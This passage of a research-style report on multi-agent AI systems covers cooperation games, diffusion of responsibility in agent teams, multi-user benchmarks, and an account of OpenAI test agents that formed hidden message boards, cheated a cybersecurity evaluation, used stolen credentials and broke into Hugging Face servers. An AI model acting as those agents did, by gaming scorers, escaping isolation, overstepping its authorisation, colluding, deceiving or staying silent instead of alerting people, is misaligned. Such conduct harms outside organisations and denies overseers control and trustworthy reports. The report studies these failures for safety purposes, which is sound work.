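| Contributing to a shared fund | 65% | 4% |
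| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Sharing a limited resource | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, between 81 and 91 percent of users ended up with selfish agents. Small groups did better partly because some happened to contain only cooperative agents, and those agents earned so much that other users copied them. If half of all users have cooperative agents, one in 16 groups of four will be entirely cooperative, but a group of 64 practically never will be.

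Users in the simulation could choose selfish instructions and copied whatever worked best, so the collapse does not show that agents turn selfish by themselves. Unlike the simulated users, real users have habits and loyalties, and they can complain or make rules. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of risk, not a forecast. They cite one real case with the same structure, in which AI companies' crawlers, competing to download training data, overloaded small code-hosting sites and took some offline.

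No model cooperated best in every game. Gemini's strategies did well in the shared-fund game even when every agent in the group had selfish instructions. But when 64 of its cooperative agents shared the limited resource, they reached only about 50 percent of the scale.

### Whether stronger models cooperate better

The server experiment is the best evidence that they do. Newer and more capable Claude models reached truces more often than Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and usually settled within two hours. Anthropic suggests that the two older models kept escalating because they failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

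But capability also helps an agent win a fight. Anthropic points out that the Mythos models often locked out the others before they made peace, and that models better at carrying out plans can use force sooner. In another Anthropic experiment, agents could talk during a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. The agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

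The vending results follow no steady trend either. Claude models became less deceptive with Opus 4.8 and more deceptive with Fable 5. GPT-5.5 refused every offer to join a cartel, while GPT-5.6 Sol proposed one and broke it. These reversals between closely related models suggest that training matters at least as much as capability. Anderson expects the dangers to depend on the kind of training, since agents trained to work as a team may go along too readily with the group, and agents trained to compete may learn to exploit others.

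Better cooperation between agents can harm people outside the group. Fish and colleagues cite a study of human managers in which those with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills started more price wars. An agent that understands what its rivals want can use that knowledge to arrange a truce on a server or a cartel in a market. Remedies such as arbitration and reputation could also either help or harm outsiders. With records of whether Sol kept its promises, its rivals might have refused its offer of a $2.15 minimum price, but they could also have used such records to find more reliable partners for a cartel.

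## Why a team of agents can act less safely than one

Agents that share a goal can fail together when each does its own part properly but none of them checks whether their combined work is safe. This can happen even if they don't compete, lie or copy one another. Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to do less about a danger when others could also deal with it. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané studied it in the 1960s in people who witnessed an emergency, and researchers now look for the same pattern in teams of AI agents.

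### When extra agents help

Suppose an agent working alone checks its finished work for danger half the time, and a check always finds the danger. It then misses the danger 50 percent of the time. Now suppose five agents share the job, and each checks only 10 percent of the time because another agent might do it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them checks is $0.9^5$, or 59 percent. Both arrangements average half a check per job, but the team sometimes checks the same job more than once, so it leaves more jobs unchecked.

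If a lone agent checks with probability $p$, and each of $n$ team members checks with probability $q$, the team is safer when

$$1-(1-q)^n>p$$

With $p=0.5$ and five agents, the team is safer than a lone agent if $q$ is above about 13 percent. Each agent could check just over a quarter as often as it would alone without making the team more dangerous, so it seems easy for a team to be safer.

The formula assumes that agents check independently, but copies of one model tend to skip the same checks. If the five agents always check or skip together, the team misses the danger 90 percent of the time. An agent also needs access to the information that would reveal the danger. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, describe several customer service agents that each give a customer credit within their own limit, while the total exceeds the company's cap. An agent that checks only its own payment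 won't detect the problem, even if it checks repeatedly.

Finally, an agent that notices a danger has to act on it. If five agents each check 30 percent of the time, at least one notices the danger in 83 percent of cases. But if each agent that notices acts only 30 percent of the time, the team prevents the harm in 38 percent of cases. A lone agent that checks half the time and always acts prevents it in 50 percent.

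### Organisations that behave worse than their members

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with organisations of agents running on the same model on 12 tasks. In ten of them, a client wanted a business proposal, and the obvious way to please the client resembled conduct that US federal agencies had punished. One client was a regional bank that wanted more customers and higher profits, which a real lender had achieved through discriminatory loans. The other two tasks were to write software that recommends news articles and software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

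With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. The ethics score, given by another AI model, mostly measures how well a proposal follows the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. On a scale from 1 to 7, single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher. Some of this gap came from refusals, which received perfect ethics scores. A single agent that refuses ends the project, but when one member of an organisation refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. With all refusals excluded, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from organisations also scored those proposals lower, averaging 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.72 for single agents.

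The transcripts suggest how ethical concerns got lost. Agents with broad roles raised objections, while those doing financial projections or web searches did not. Agents that reviewed others' work did little to catch problems. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, but it approved the proposal without mentioning that the two conflicted.

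Poor checking was a known weakness of agent teams before anyone measured its effect on safety. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted failures into 14 types under three main groups, one of which covers problems with verifying finished work.

### Nine agents and a sepsis classifier

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tried to explain and close the gap. They reused the two software tasks and the consulting scenarios, and tested five Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. For the software tasks, they compared one coding agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager split the work into eight parts, one for each coder. The coders could not message one another. They ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times.

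In the sepsis task, agents wrote a program that decided whether to treat or discharge each of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. No program could meet both targets, because catching 95 percent of cases means treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of about $1,445, while a $1,000 average allows only 14 to be treated. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught.

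Teams caught fewer cases than single agents with all five models. The gap was largest, at 59 percentage points, with Mythos Preview, the most capable model. It was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

With the best remedy, Mythos Preview teams caught 84 percentage points more patients than ordinary Mythos Preview teams did. Since no team can catch more than 100 percent, the ordinary teams must have caught under 16 percent, or fewer than five of the 28 patients. Treating 14 patients at random would catch about four and still meet the budget. The failure looks more like an untested program than a decision to put money before patients. The single agents weren't safe either, since by the same arithmetic they caught between 60 and 75 percent.

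In the news task, agents wrote a program that picked 50 articles to recommend from a pool of 90, half of which were misinformation. False articles attracted more views, so a program that optimized for views recommended more of them. The safety score was the share of recommended articles that were genuine. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's gap on one task is therefore a poor guide to its gap on another.

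The consulting results were more mixed. Teams produced clearly less ethical proposals than single agents with Opus 4.1 and somewhat less ethical ones with Opus 4.7, while the gaps were smaller with the other models. The comparison covers only runs that produced a proposal and a score, which in one case excluded 124 of 150 single-agent runs. If many of those agents refused the task, the figures understate how much more cautious single agents were than teams.

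### How much of the gap is diffusion of responsibility

To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had an AI model read every transcript from the software tasks. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had seen harmful results, and whether any had tried to fix them. It also noted when an agent said fixing the problem was somebody else's job or argued that it did not need fixing.

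On the sepsis task, teams running on Mythos Preview tested less often than single agents, discovered harm less often and were less likely to fix what they discovered. Across all five models, the share of cases caught was 24.1 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Controlling for whether anyone had tested the program reduced the gap to 18.4 points. Also controlling for whether anyone had found harm reduced it to 16.8, and adding whether anyone had tried to fix the harm reduced it to 3.9. Together, the three behaviours account for 84 percent of the gap, mostly because of differences in whether agents tried to fix harm.

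The 84 percent is probably the least reliable number in the study. The researchers randomly assigned the team structure, but not the testing and fixing, so other differences between the runs could explain part of the figure. The model reading the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. Some coders may have skipped the test because their instructions covered only one part of the program. The effect on patients is the same, but the cause in those cases would be a gap in the instructions more than coders leaving the job to their colleagues.

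On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16 percent of the gap, which was not statistically significant. Teams there found harm in about 7 percent of runs, compared with 27 percent on the sepsis task. Something else must explain most of the gap, possibly a lack of fixed safeguards. Shen and colleagues found that single agents usually combined a language model with such safeguards, for example filtering out unverified sources, while teams almost always relied on the language model alone. The safeguards may have been lost when the manager divided up the work.

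### Which remedies worked

Srinivasan and colleagues then tested remedies one at a time. One was a safety lead, a coder whom the manager made responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to edit any file. Another was a safety specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work and shared with every coder. The table shows how many percentage points each remedy added to an ordinary team's safety score, averaged across all five models.

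| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

Combining a safety lead with the specification was the most reliable remedy. A safety lead alone was enough on the sepsis task for most models but did almost nothing on the news task. The lead seemed to work by getting teams to test the program and fix the problems they found, while the specification barely changed how often they tested and probably made each coder more cautious about its own part. In the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the team's score above the single agent's.

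The group chat had unpredictable effects. On the sepsis task, it raised the score by 54 points with Mythos Preview and 16 with Opus 4.7, but lowered it slightly with Opus 4.6. Reviews by separate reviewers, fellow coders or the manager did not reliably close the gap, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the system did not close the sepsis gap either, nor did having coders report concerns to the manager. When eight coders are equally responsible, each can still leave the job to the other seven. The safety lead differed because one agent had both the duty to check everything and the power to change it.

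The goals in these tasks conflict by design, so a safer choice is also more expensive or less popular. The researchers used the single agent's choice as their target because it shows what a fully informed agent would do. They do not show that this choice strikes the right balance between lives and money.

### One agent per user or one for everyone

Unlike the coders, who all worked for the same client, the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each served a different user but drew on a shared resource. The researchers compared these teams with a single coordinator agent that served all the users. They tested up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 77 scenarios in four settings, and turned 74 of them into a benchmark called MAMUBench. Most of the scores measure how well the group was served, so they bear on safety less directly than missed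 sepsis cases do.

In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight on a shared computing budget that could not cover them all. Opus 5 teams achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, compared with 64 percent for the coordinator. Agents in larger teams often did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a group can get more done while treating some of its users badly.

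In the second setting, a queue of code changes awaited a software release that had room for only some of them. Opus 5 teams delivered 81 percent of the best possible value, compared with 92 percent for the coordinator. The coordinator almost always merged the most valuable changes first, which the teams often failed to do.

In the third, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, and their agents had to move routine appointments to fit them in. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70 percent of the time and the coordinator 85 percent. In 80 percent of the cases the team missed, some agent had all the facts by the end, so having the facts split among agents was not the main problem. The agents often booked a later day instead of moving someone else's appointment. Opus 5 teams did better when their agents could not message one another and had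 only the shared calendar and patient notes.

In the fourth, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In 94 to 99 percent of team runs that placed an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But in only 47 to 67 percent of those runs was the message in that agent's context when it placed the order or booking. Agents also changed orders against the user's wishes in at least 65 percent of runs, and Claude agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half.

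### Why the fixes differed

Each setting needed its own fix because the agents were failing for different reasons. In the computing budget setting, no agent was deciding which jobs mattered most. A team lead told to rank jobs by value fixed this, and teams of four and eight then beat the coordinator. In the release queue, giving the agents the priority order and having a lead drop the last change brought teams to 97 percent. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead.

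The clinic agents needed more explicit instructions to act. Paliskara and colleagues told them to book urgent patients the same day, to use information from any caller and to finish the booking before ending the call. With Opus 5, the team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios then rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. The coordinator, a single agent, scored 84.3 percent without the new instructions, so the result does not show that a team beats a single agent when both have them.

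Letting only a lead agent place the group order made almost no difference. In reruns of failed Opus 5 runs, 47 percent honoured the request with this change, compared with 46 percent with no change. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73 percent. Using a lead did not help because the lead had not read the messages either.

Some of these fixes need someone with authority over all the agents, and there may be no such person when the agents' users don't know each other. A coordinator also requires every user to trust one agent with their requests. A shop or booking site could still require agents to read their messages before paying.

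### Compute, prompts and newer models

The gaps do not come from teams having too little computing power. In Paliskara and colleagues' benchmark, an Opus 5 team whose agents could exchange messages used about 3.4 billion tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) to run every scenario once. All the arrangements together used 5.4 billion, so the team used more than the coordinator and still did worse. Srinivasan and colleagues did not match computing power between the team and the single agent, but nine agents presumably used more than a single agent.

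Teams of agents can also be less accurate than a single agent. Lin (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent under the same conditions, using the older model GPT-4.1. At most one system beat the single agent, and the other five were less accurate and cost more for what they achieved. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models did worse together than one alone.

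Better prompts can close much of the gap, but the evidence suggests that assigning a specific duty works better than giving a general reminder. Rules against overriding other users improved the group orders but did not bring the teams close to the coordinator's performance. Similarly, telling every coder to care about safety failed on the sepsis task.

Newer models have not reliably solved the problem. Shen and colleagues found that switching from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap on the consulting and sepsis tasks, but not on the news task. The sepsis gap was large again with Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, in teams with a different structure. Evidence from other companies' models is thinner. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two GPT models, but one scored poorly on ethics even when working alone, and the other often could not format its emails. In the settings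 with several users, GPT-5.6 Sol teams trailed their coordinator, at 57 percent against 93 percent in the clinic when facts arrived over several calls. None of the three studies covers the most recent models.

### When teams do better

Peers can also make an agent more careful. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same workplace tasks but varied the influences on them, including what their peers told them. In one example, an agent acted safely when its peers and user urged caution and unsafely when they pressed for shortcuts. Harmful influences from users, peers or stored memories raised the rates of unsafe behaviour for all six models, by 21 to 48 percentage points depending on the kind of harm. A team with good habits may therefore protect a member that would have acted unsafely alone, although the researchers staged these influences and did not test habits that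 a team had developed itself.

Teams do best when the work divides into independent parts. In Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, the 45 agents with a shared forum found far more vulnerabilities than the isolated agents, but they also produced more output, about 27 million tokens compared with 6.5 million, according to *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the study. Roughly half of the team's finds were also in parts of the code that the isolated agents had not been told to search. In the parts that both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability.

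The team still added something, because only 12 vulnerabilities appeared on both lists. Its agents chose where to look, built their own tools and began to specialise. The search also avoided the weakness of the sepsis teams, because one agent's find counts even if the other 44 find nothing. In the sepsis task, eight well-written parts could still combine into a program that sends sick patients home. A separate agent was assigned to judge whether each reported vulnerability was new and real, so checking did not depend on an agent volunteering.

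## Agent groups that formed without instruction in 2026

Twice in 2026, agents that OpenAI had given separate tasks found one another and organised themselves, whereas in team experiments researchers choose the agents and decide how they can communicate. One group traded answers on an old German website. The other attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation.

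### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German programming wiki that people had edited only about twenty times in the previous decade. In September, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues revealed that AI agents had been using it as a message board. Willison (2026) summarises their reconstruction of what happened in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

The agents were working on timed research tasks, for which OpenAI let them read the web but not write to it. They began posting links on DseWiki on 24 May, and a moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June. Two weeks later, activity surged to about 13,000 edits in a week. Agents left answers for one another, apparently to help them finish in time. When they noticed the moderator deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ and posted directions to the copies.

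The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst in early July. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that they stopped after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggests that staff had noticed. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) reports a total of about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names. The number of agents may differ from the number of names, because nothing tied a name to a single agent. Three posts called the group a "swarm", according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

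The agents traded answers, and noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* describes tools and instructions that they left for later arrivals. Their activity was therefore more than an accumulation of separate notes. It is unclear how so many of them came to choose the same obscure site. Willison suggests that training may have taught the model to look there. If so, the agents' arrival at the wiki had a common cause, even though they influenced one another once they were there.

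Fortune (2026) reports activity similar to DseWiki's on 12 other websites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers were still finding more. Researchers think a different set of agents attacked Hugging Face, because the agents on these sites had permission to use the web and the attackers did not.

### How isolated agents found one another

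The record of the Hugging Face case is much fuller. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research read roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs events from these transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages.

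The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but they all installed software from the same internal store.

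One agent with an impossible task noticed signs of the others in the store. It reasoned that "other agents may solve same or related tasks" and left a request for ideas late on 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." Newcomers often understood terse messages at once, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

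Impossible tasks seem to have driven most of this activity. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 percent), and OpenAI found that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to take part the longer OpenAI let them work.

By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Of those that Wijk and colleagues could classify, about half shared information or ideas, a quarter were questions or requests, and 5 percent explicitly coordinated work. A reproduction number would be hard to interpret because many agents found the board on their own while searching the store for a way to cheat.

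Agents had left messages for each other in the store before the July board appeared. In May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there reading "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!", and others added their own notes. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to a later ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that stopping the run was not required. Heavy use by agents crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, and agents were communicating again within a day of the tests restarting on 7 July.

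### A coordinator and home-made rules

About ten hours after the first message on the main July board, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent reasoned, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything," and began assigning work to others.

This coordinator sent about a fifth of all assignments at first and about a twentieth by 11 July, after other coordinators had become more active. Agents often divided up the work it gave them and passed parts on. Nine of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work that began with the coordinator. The coordinator had no known way to force other agents to comply. Simon calls the result a hierarchy only in the limited sense that some agents came to direct others.

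The agents also made rules for the things they shared. They used a HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and a VETO to block a proposed action, and an "owner" was responsible for a particular file or project. In one team, only agent B was allowed to write a certain file to the store. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D had a working copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how another agent had handled a similar case and announced a countdown. Nobody objected, so D uploaded its copy, and B later thanked it.

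The rules did not always work well. One agent proposed a riskier action and gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto it before going ahead. Other agents ignored a HOLD or overwrote one another's work.

Some conventions had more than one inventor. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, had the same idea because the main list of messages had grown too long. The two agents probably reached the same solution because they were alike and had the same problem. The next day, another agent looked at a peer's new mailbox and copied the pattern within minutes.

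On 13 July, after an agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents began adding cryptographic signatures to important messages so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, and they signed 429 messages that day. One agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

### A false belief and the sacrifices it encouraged

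Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the right flags without solving the tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scorer would have passed agents that submitted those flags.

The agents kept looking for a way to cheat. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. They thought that even seeing a flag obtained the wrong way would disqualify them, and they called agents that had seen one "poisoned". Much of the group's later work, including the attack on Hugging Face, followed from this mistake.

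Willison calls it a "collective superstition". Simon points out that agents became more certain as others agreed, although all were repeating the same untested claim. Signatures could not solve this because they show who made a claim, not whether it is true. Direct feedback was also scarce because OpenAI's system shut an agent down once it had submitted its answer, so the agent could not tell the others whether it had passed.

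The belief also made agents more willing to sacrifice their own tasks. Some experiments were likely to crash an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing, and only other agents would benefit from the result. The coordinator assigned recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left. One agent that had promised to take part tried to delay, but decided to keep its promise after another agent reminded it that it was already poisoned and that the experiment "saves hundreds". An agent with a very large remaining budget also gave in, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

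But its utility was not near zero, because a poisoned agent had seen a flag that would have earned it a pass. Agents that abandoned their tasks this way gave up a pass they could have had.

Not every agent was willing to take the risk. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment prepared to run it, but cancelled after estimating the risk to its own task at perhaps 20 percent and deciding that the other agents would learn too little.

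### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents suspected that Hugging Face held records of earlier test runs that could reveal how the scorer worked. They escaped their own isolation and got past the company's defences by combining leaked login details with software flaws, some previously unknown.

Early on 11 July, one agent showed that it could read private files on a Hugging Face server. Until then, about 20 percent of the agents on the board had been involved in the attack, but hundreds more joined within hours. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

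About 700 agents joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven leading coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but think something outside the group probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents a week later.

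The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Many gave more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
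| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

Only a quarter mentioned an assignment, so most do not seem to have joined because a coordinator told them to. The two reports differ slightly on the main motive. OpenAI emphasises the agents' search for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think learning about the scorer mattered more, because it was the main motive for about 60 of the 100 agents, compared with roughly 30 for solutions or other agents' records. However, they did not check the classification closely, and the two motives often overlap.

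### What agents reasoned about peers and permission

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but such doubts very rarely changed what they did. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another admitted the same but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen login details.

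Agents sometimes asked one another for permission instead of considering what their users had allowed. One asked the others for consent to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. It dropped the idea when another agent vetoed the email on the grounds that it would manipulate a real person. But relying on peers could also remove a limit on what an agent did. An agent that had obtained login details for a cloud service decided it was free to see what they gave access to, because nobody on the board had posted a HOLD.

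Wijk and colleagues found no agent that alerted a person, and only three to six that considered it. One reasoned that its task did not include reporting exposed login details, and another saw no user it could tell. Some posted warnings on the board instead, where the readers were other agents taking part in the cheating.

This resembles the diffusion of responsibility in the sepsis teams, but it is unclear whether being in a group caused the silence, because the investigators had no comparison with agents that discovered a similar attack while working alone. The agents also had no obvious way to report what they saw, although they did not look for one.

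### Influence between separate test runs

Agents could affect later test runs through what they left behind, even when the two groups never ran at the same time. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different internal model, found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access to it. A later set of agents also rediscovered the message board and began signing messages the same way the first group had.

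OpenAI is not the only company whose agents have improvised message boards, according to Wijk and colleagues.

### Competing explanations

One explanation is that OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents. Its models learn to divide a task among subagents, which exchange information through an official tool. The internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack was also trained for persistence and collaboration. OpenAI reviewed past training and found that agents had occasionally improvised channels when the official tool was switched off, and that training had reinforced this. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

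This would explain why agents answered strangers and accepted assignments so readily, but not why they used the collaboration to cheat, which reward-seeking explains better. Training rewards a model for passing a task, so the model can learn to pass by unintended means, and an impossible task leaves no honest way to pass. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that produced the internal model.

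An agent interested only in its own reward should take what it can from a message board and give little back, but Wijk and colleagues did not notice such free-riding. The volunteers' sacrifices are weaker evidence against self-interest than they first appear, because many volunteers believed they could no longer pass. Still, an agent with nothing to lose needs a reason to help others, which training in collaboration could provide.

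The agents on the board were also an unusual group. Wijk and colleagues describe how many of them got there by searching for a way to cheat. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were only 6 percent of them. Although 90 percent of the agents on the board joined the attack, an agent picked at random from all those launched would probably have been much less likely to join.

Selection cannot explain the timing, however. The 533 agents were on the board before the attack began, but participation jumped only after one of them showed that it could read Hugging Face's files. The agents may have joined because others were joining, or the announcement may have prompted hundreds of similar agents to do what each would have done alone. Researchers could test which explanation is right by showing the announcement to separate copies of the model, with and without signs that others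 had joined.

Simon, who has studied how people communicate in disasters, explains the groups differently. When normal channels fail, people turn to whatever remains, form new groups, invent rules and make sacrifices to help strangers. He finds a similar pattern among the agents, although only the Hugging Face case has evidence of a coordinator or of sacrifice. The comparison also helps to separate how well the agents coordinated from whether their beliefs were accurate and their actions authorised. They could hand over research and check signatures while being wrong about the scorer and breaking into another company.

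The comparison with disasters is less convincing as an explanation of why the groups formed. People in a disaster have lost a means of communication they relied on, whereas OpenAI had never given these agents a way to contact one another. Most of the tens of thousands of isolated agents did not join the board. The second incident also does not independently confirm the first, because both involved agents from the same company. Simon accepts that similar training could have led agents to the same channels, but argues that a social explanation of how the group organised can also be true.

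The most plausible account combines these explanations. Impossible tasks and reward-seeking led some agents to look for ways to cheat, the shared store brought those agents together, and training in collaboration made them quick to cooperate. How much each factor contributed is unknown. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, expects such groups to become more common as agents become more capable. Capability probably did help these agents, but two incidents at one company are not enough evidence to separate its effect from that of training.

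### Limits of the evidence

OpenAI ran the tests without many of the safeguards in its products because it wanted to measure what the models could do. In preliminary experiments after the attack, it found that the software and instructions from its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. The attack is therefore poor evidence of how often OpenAI's customers would see such behaviour. But AI companies routinely test models with safeguards removed, so the same conditions will occur again.

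The outside investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all its data came from the last week of that period. It left out the first message boards in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. Nolan quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who argues that outside groups have to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew about such pressures and that these affected some editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

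The investigators' data for that period was nearly complete. They picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to agents whose transcripts they had. Their reading of the transcripts is less certain, because AI agents did most of it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and made several errors that the investigators caught only later. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, which may have made the group look better coordinated or its motives look kinder than they were. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, and the AI summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

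It is also unclear how much the agents gained by working together through the message board, because nobody has run the same agents on the same tasks in full isolation. Some experiments were possible only in a group, since an agent that ends its own run cannot use the result. But by 13 July, the group had still not found a general way to fool the scorer it imagined, and some of the coordination may have distracted agents from their goal.

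## How influence spreads through human social networks

Researchers had studied how opinions and behaviour spread among people for decades before anyone connected AI agents to one another, and ideas such as thresholds and critical mass come from that work. Some of their models describe opinions, which people can adjust by degrees, while others describe actions such as joining a strike, which a person either takes or does not.

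### Averaging other people's opinions

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a very simple model of opinions in 1974. Each person starts with a number, such as an estimate, and divides their trust among the people they listen to, possibly including themselves. In every round, each person replaces their opinion with the trust-weighted average of those people's opinions. If $T_{ij}$ is the share of trust that person $i$ places in person $j$, the rule is

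$$p_i(t+1)=\sum_j T_{ij}\,p_j(t)$$

Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, analyse a network of three people. Suppose the three are guessing how many guests will come to a party, and each round they update their guesses based on the previous guesses of the people they trust. Maya trusts Tom and Lena equally, so she takes the average of their guesses. Tom trusts only Maya and copies her guess, while Lena trusts only Tom and copies his. Maya first guesses 10, Tom 20 and Lena 60. After one round their guesses are 40, 10 and 20, and after two they are 15, 40 and 10. The swings get smaller over time, and all three guesses settle at 24.

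With these trust weights, the final answer is always two fifths of Maya's first guess, two fifths of Tom's and one fifth of Lena's. These fractions are the three people's influence weights, $s$, which add up to 1 and satisfy

$$s_j=\sum_i s_i\,T_{ij}$$

A person's influence is therefore the total trust they receive from others, weighted by the influence of each person who trusts them. Lena receives half of Maya's trust and nobody else's, so she has half of Maya's influence. Tom receives the other half of Maya's trust and all of Lena's. Google's PageRank ranks web pages in a similar way, using links in place of trust.

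Opinions settle if trust connects everyone to everyone else, at least indirectly, and at least one person gives their own opinion some weight. If nobody does, opinions may not settle. For example, two people who trust only each other, and give their own opinions no weight, will swap opinions forever.

### When a crowd is wise

Agreement is only useful if the group agrees on something close to the truth. Golub and Jackson assume that each person's first guess is the truth plus a random error, and that the errors are independent and have a mean of zero. They call a crowd wise if its final answer approaches the truth as the crowd grows, which happens exactly when the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero.

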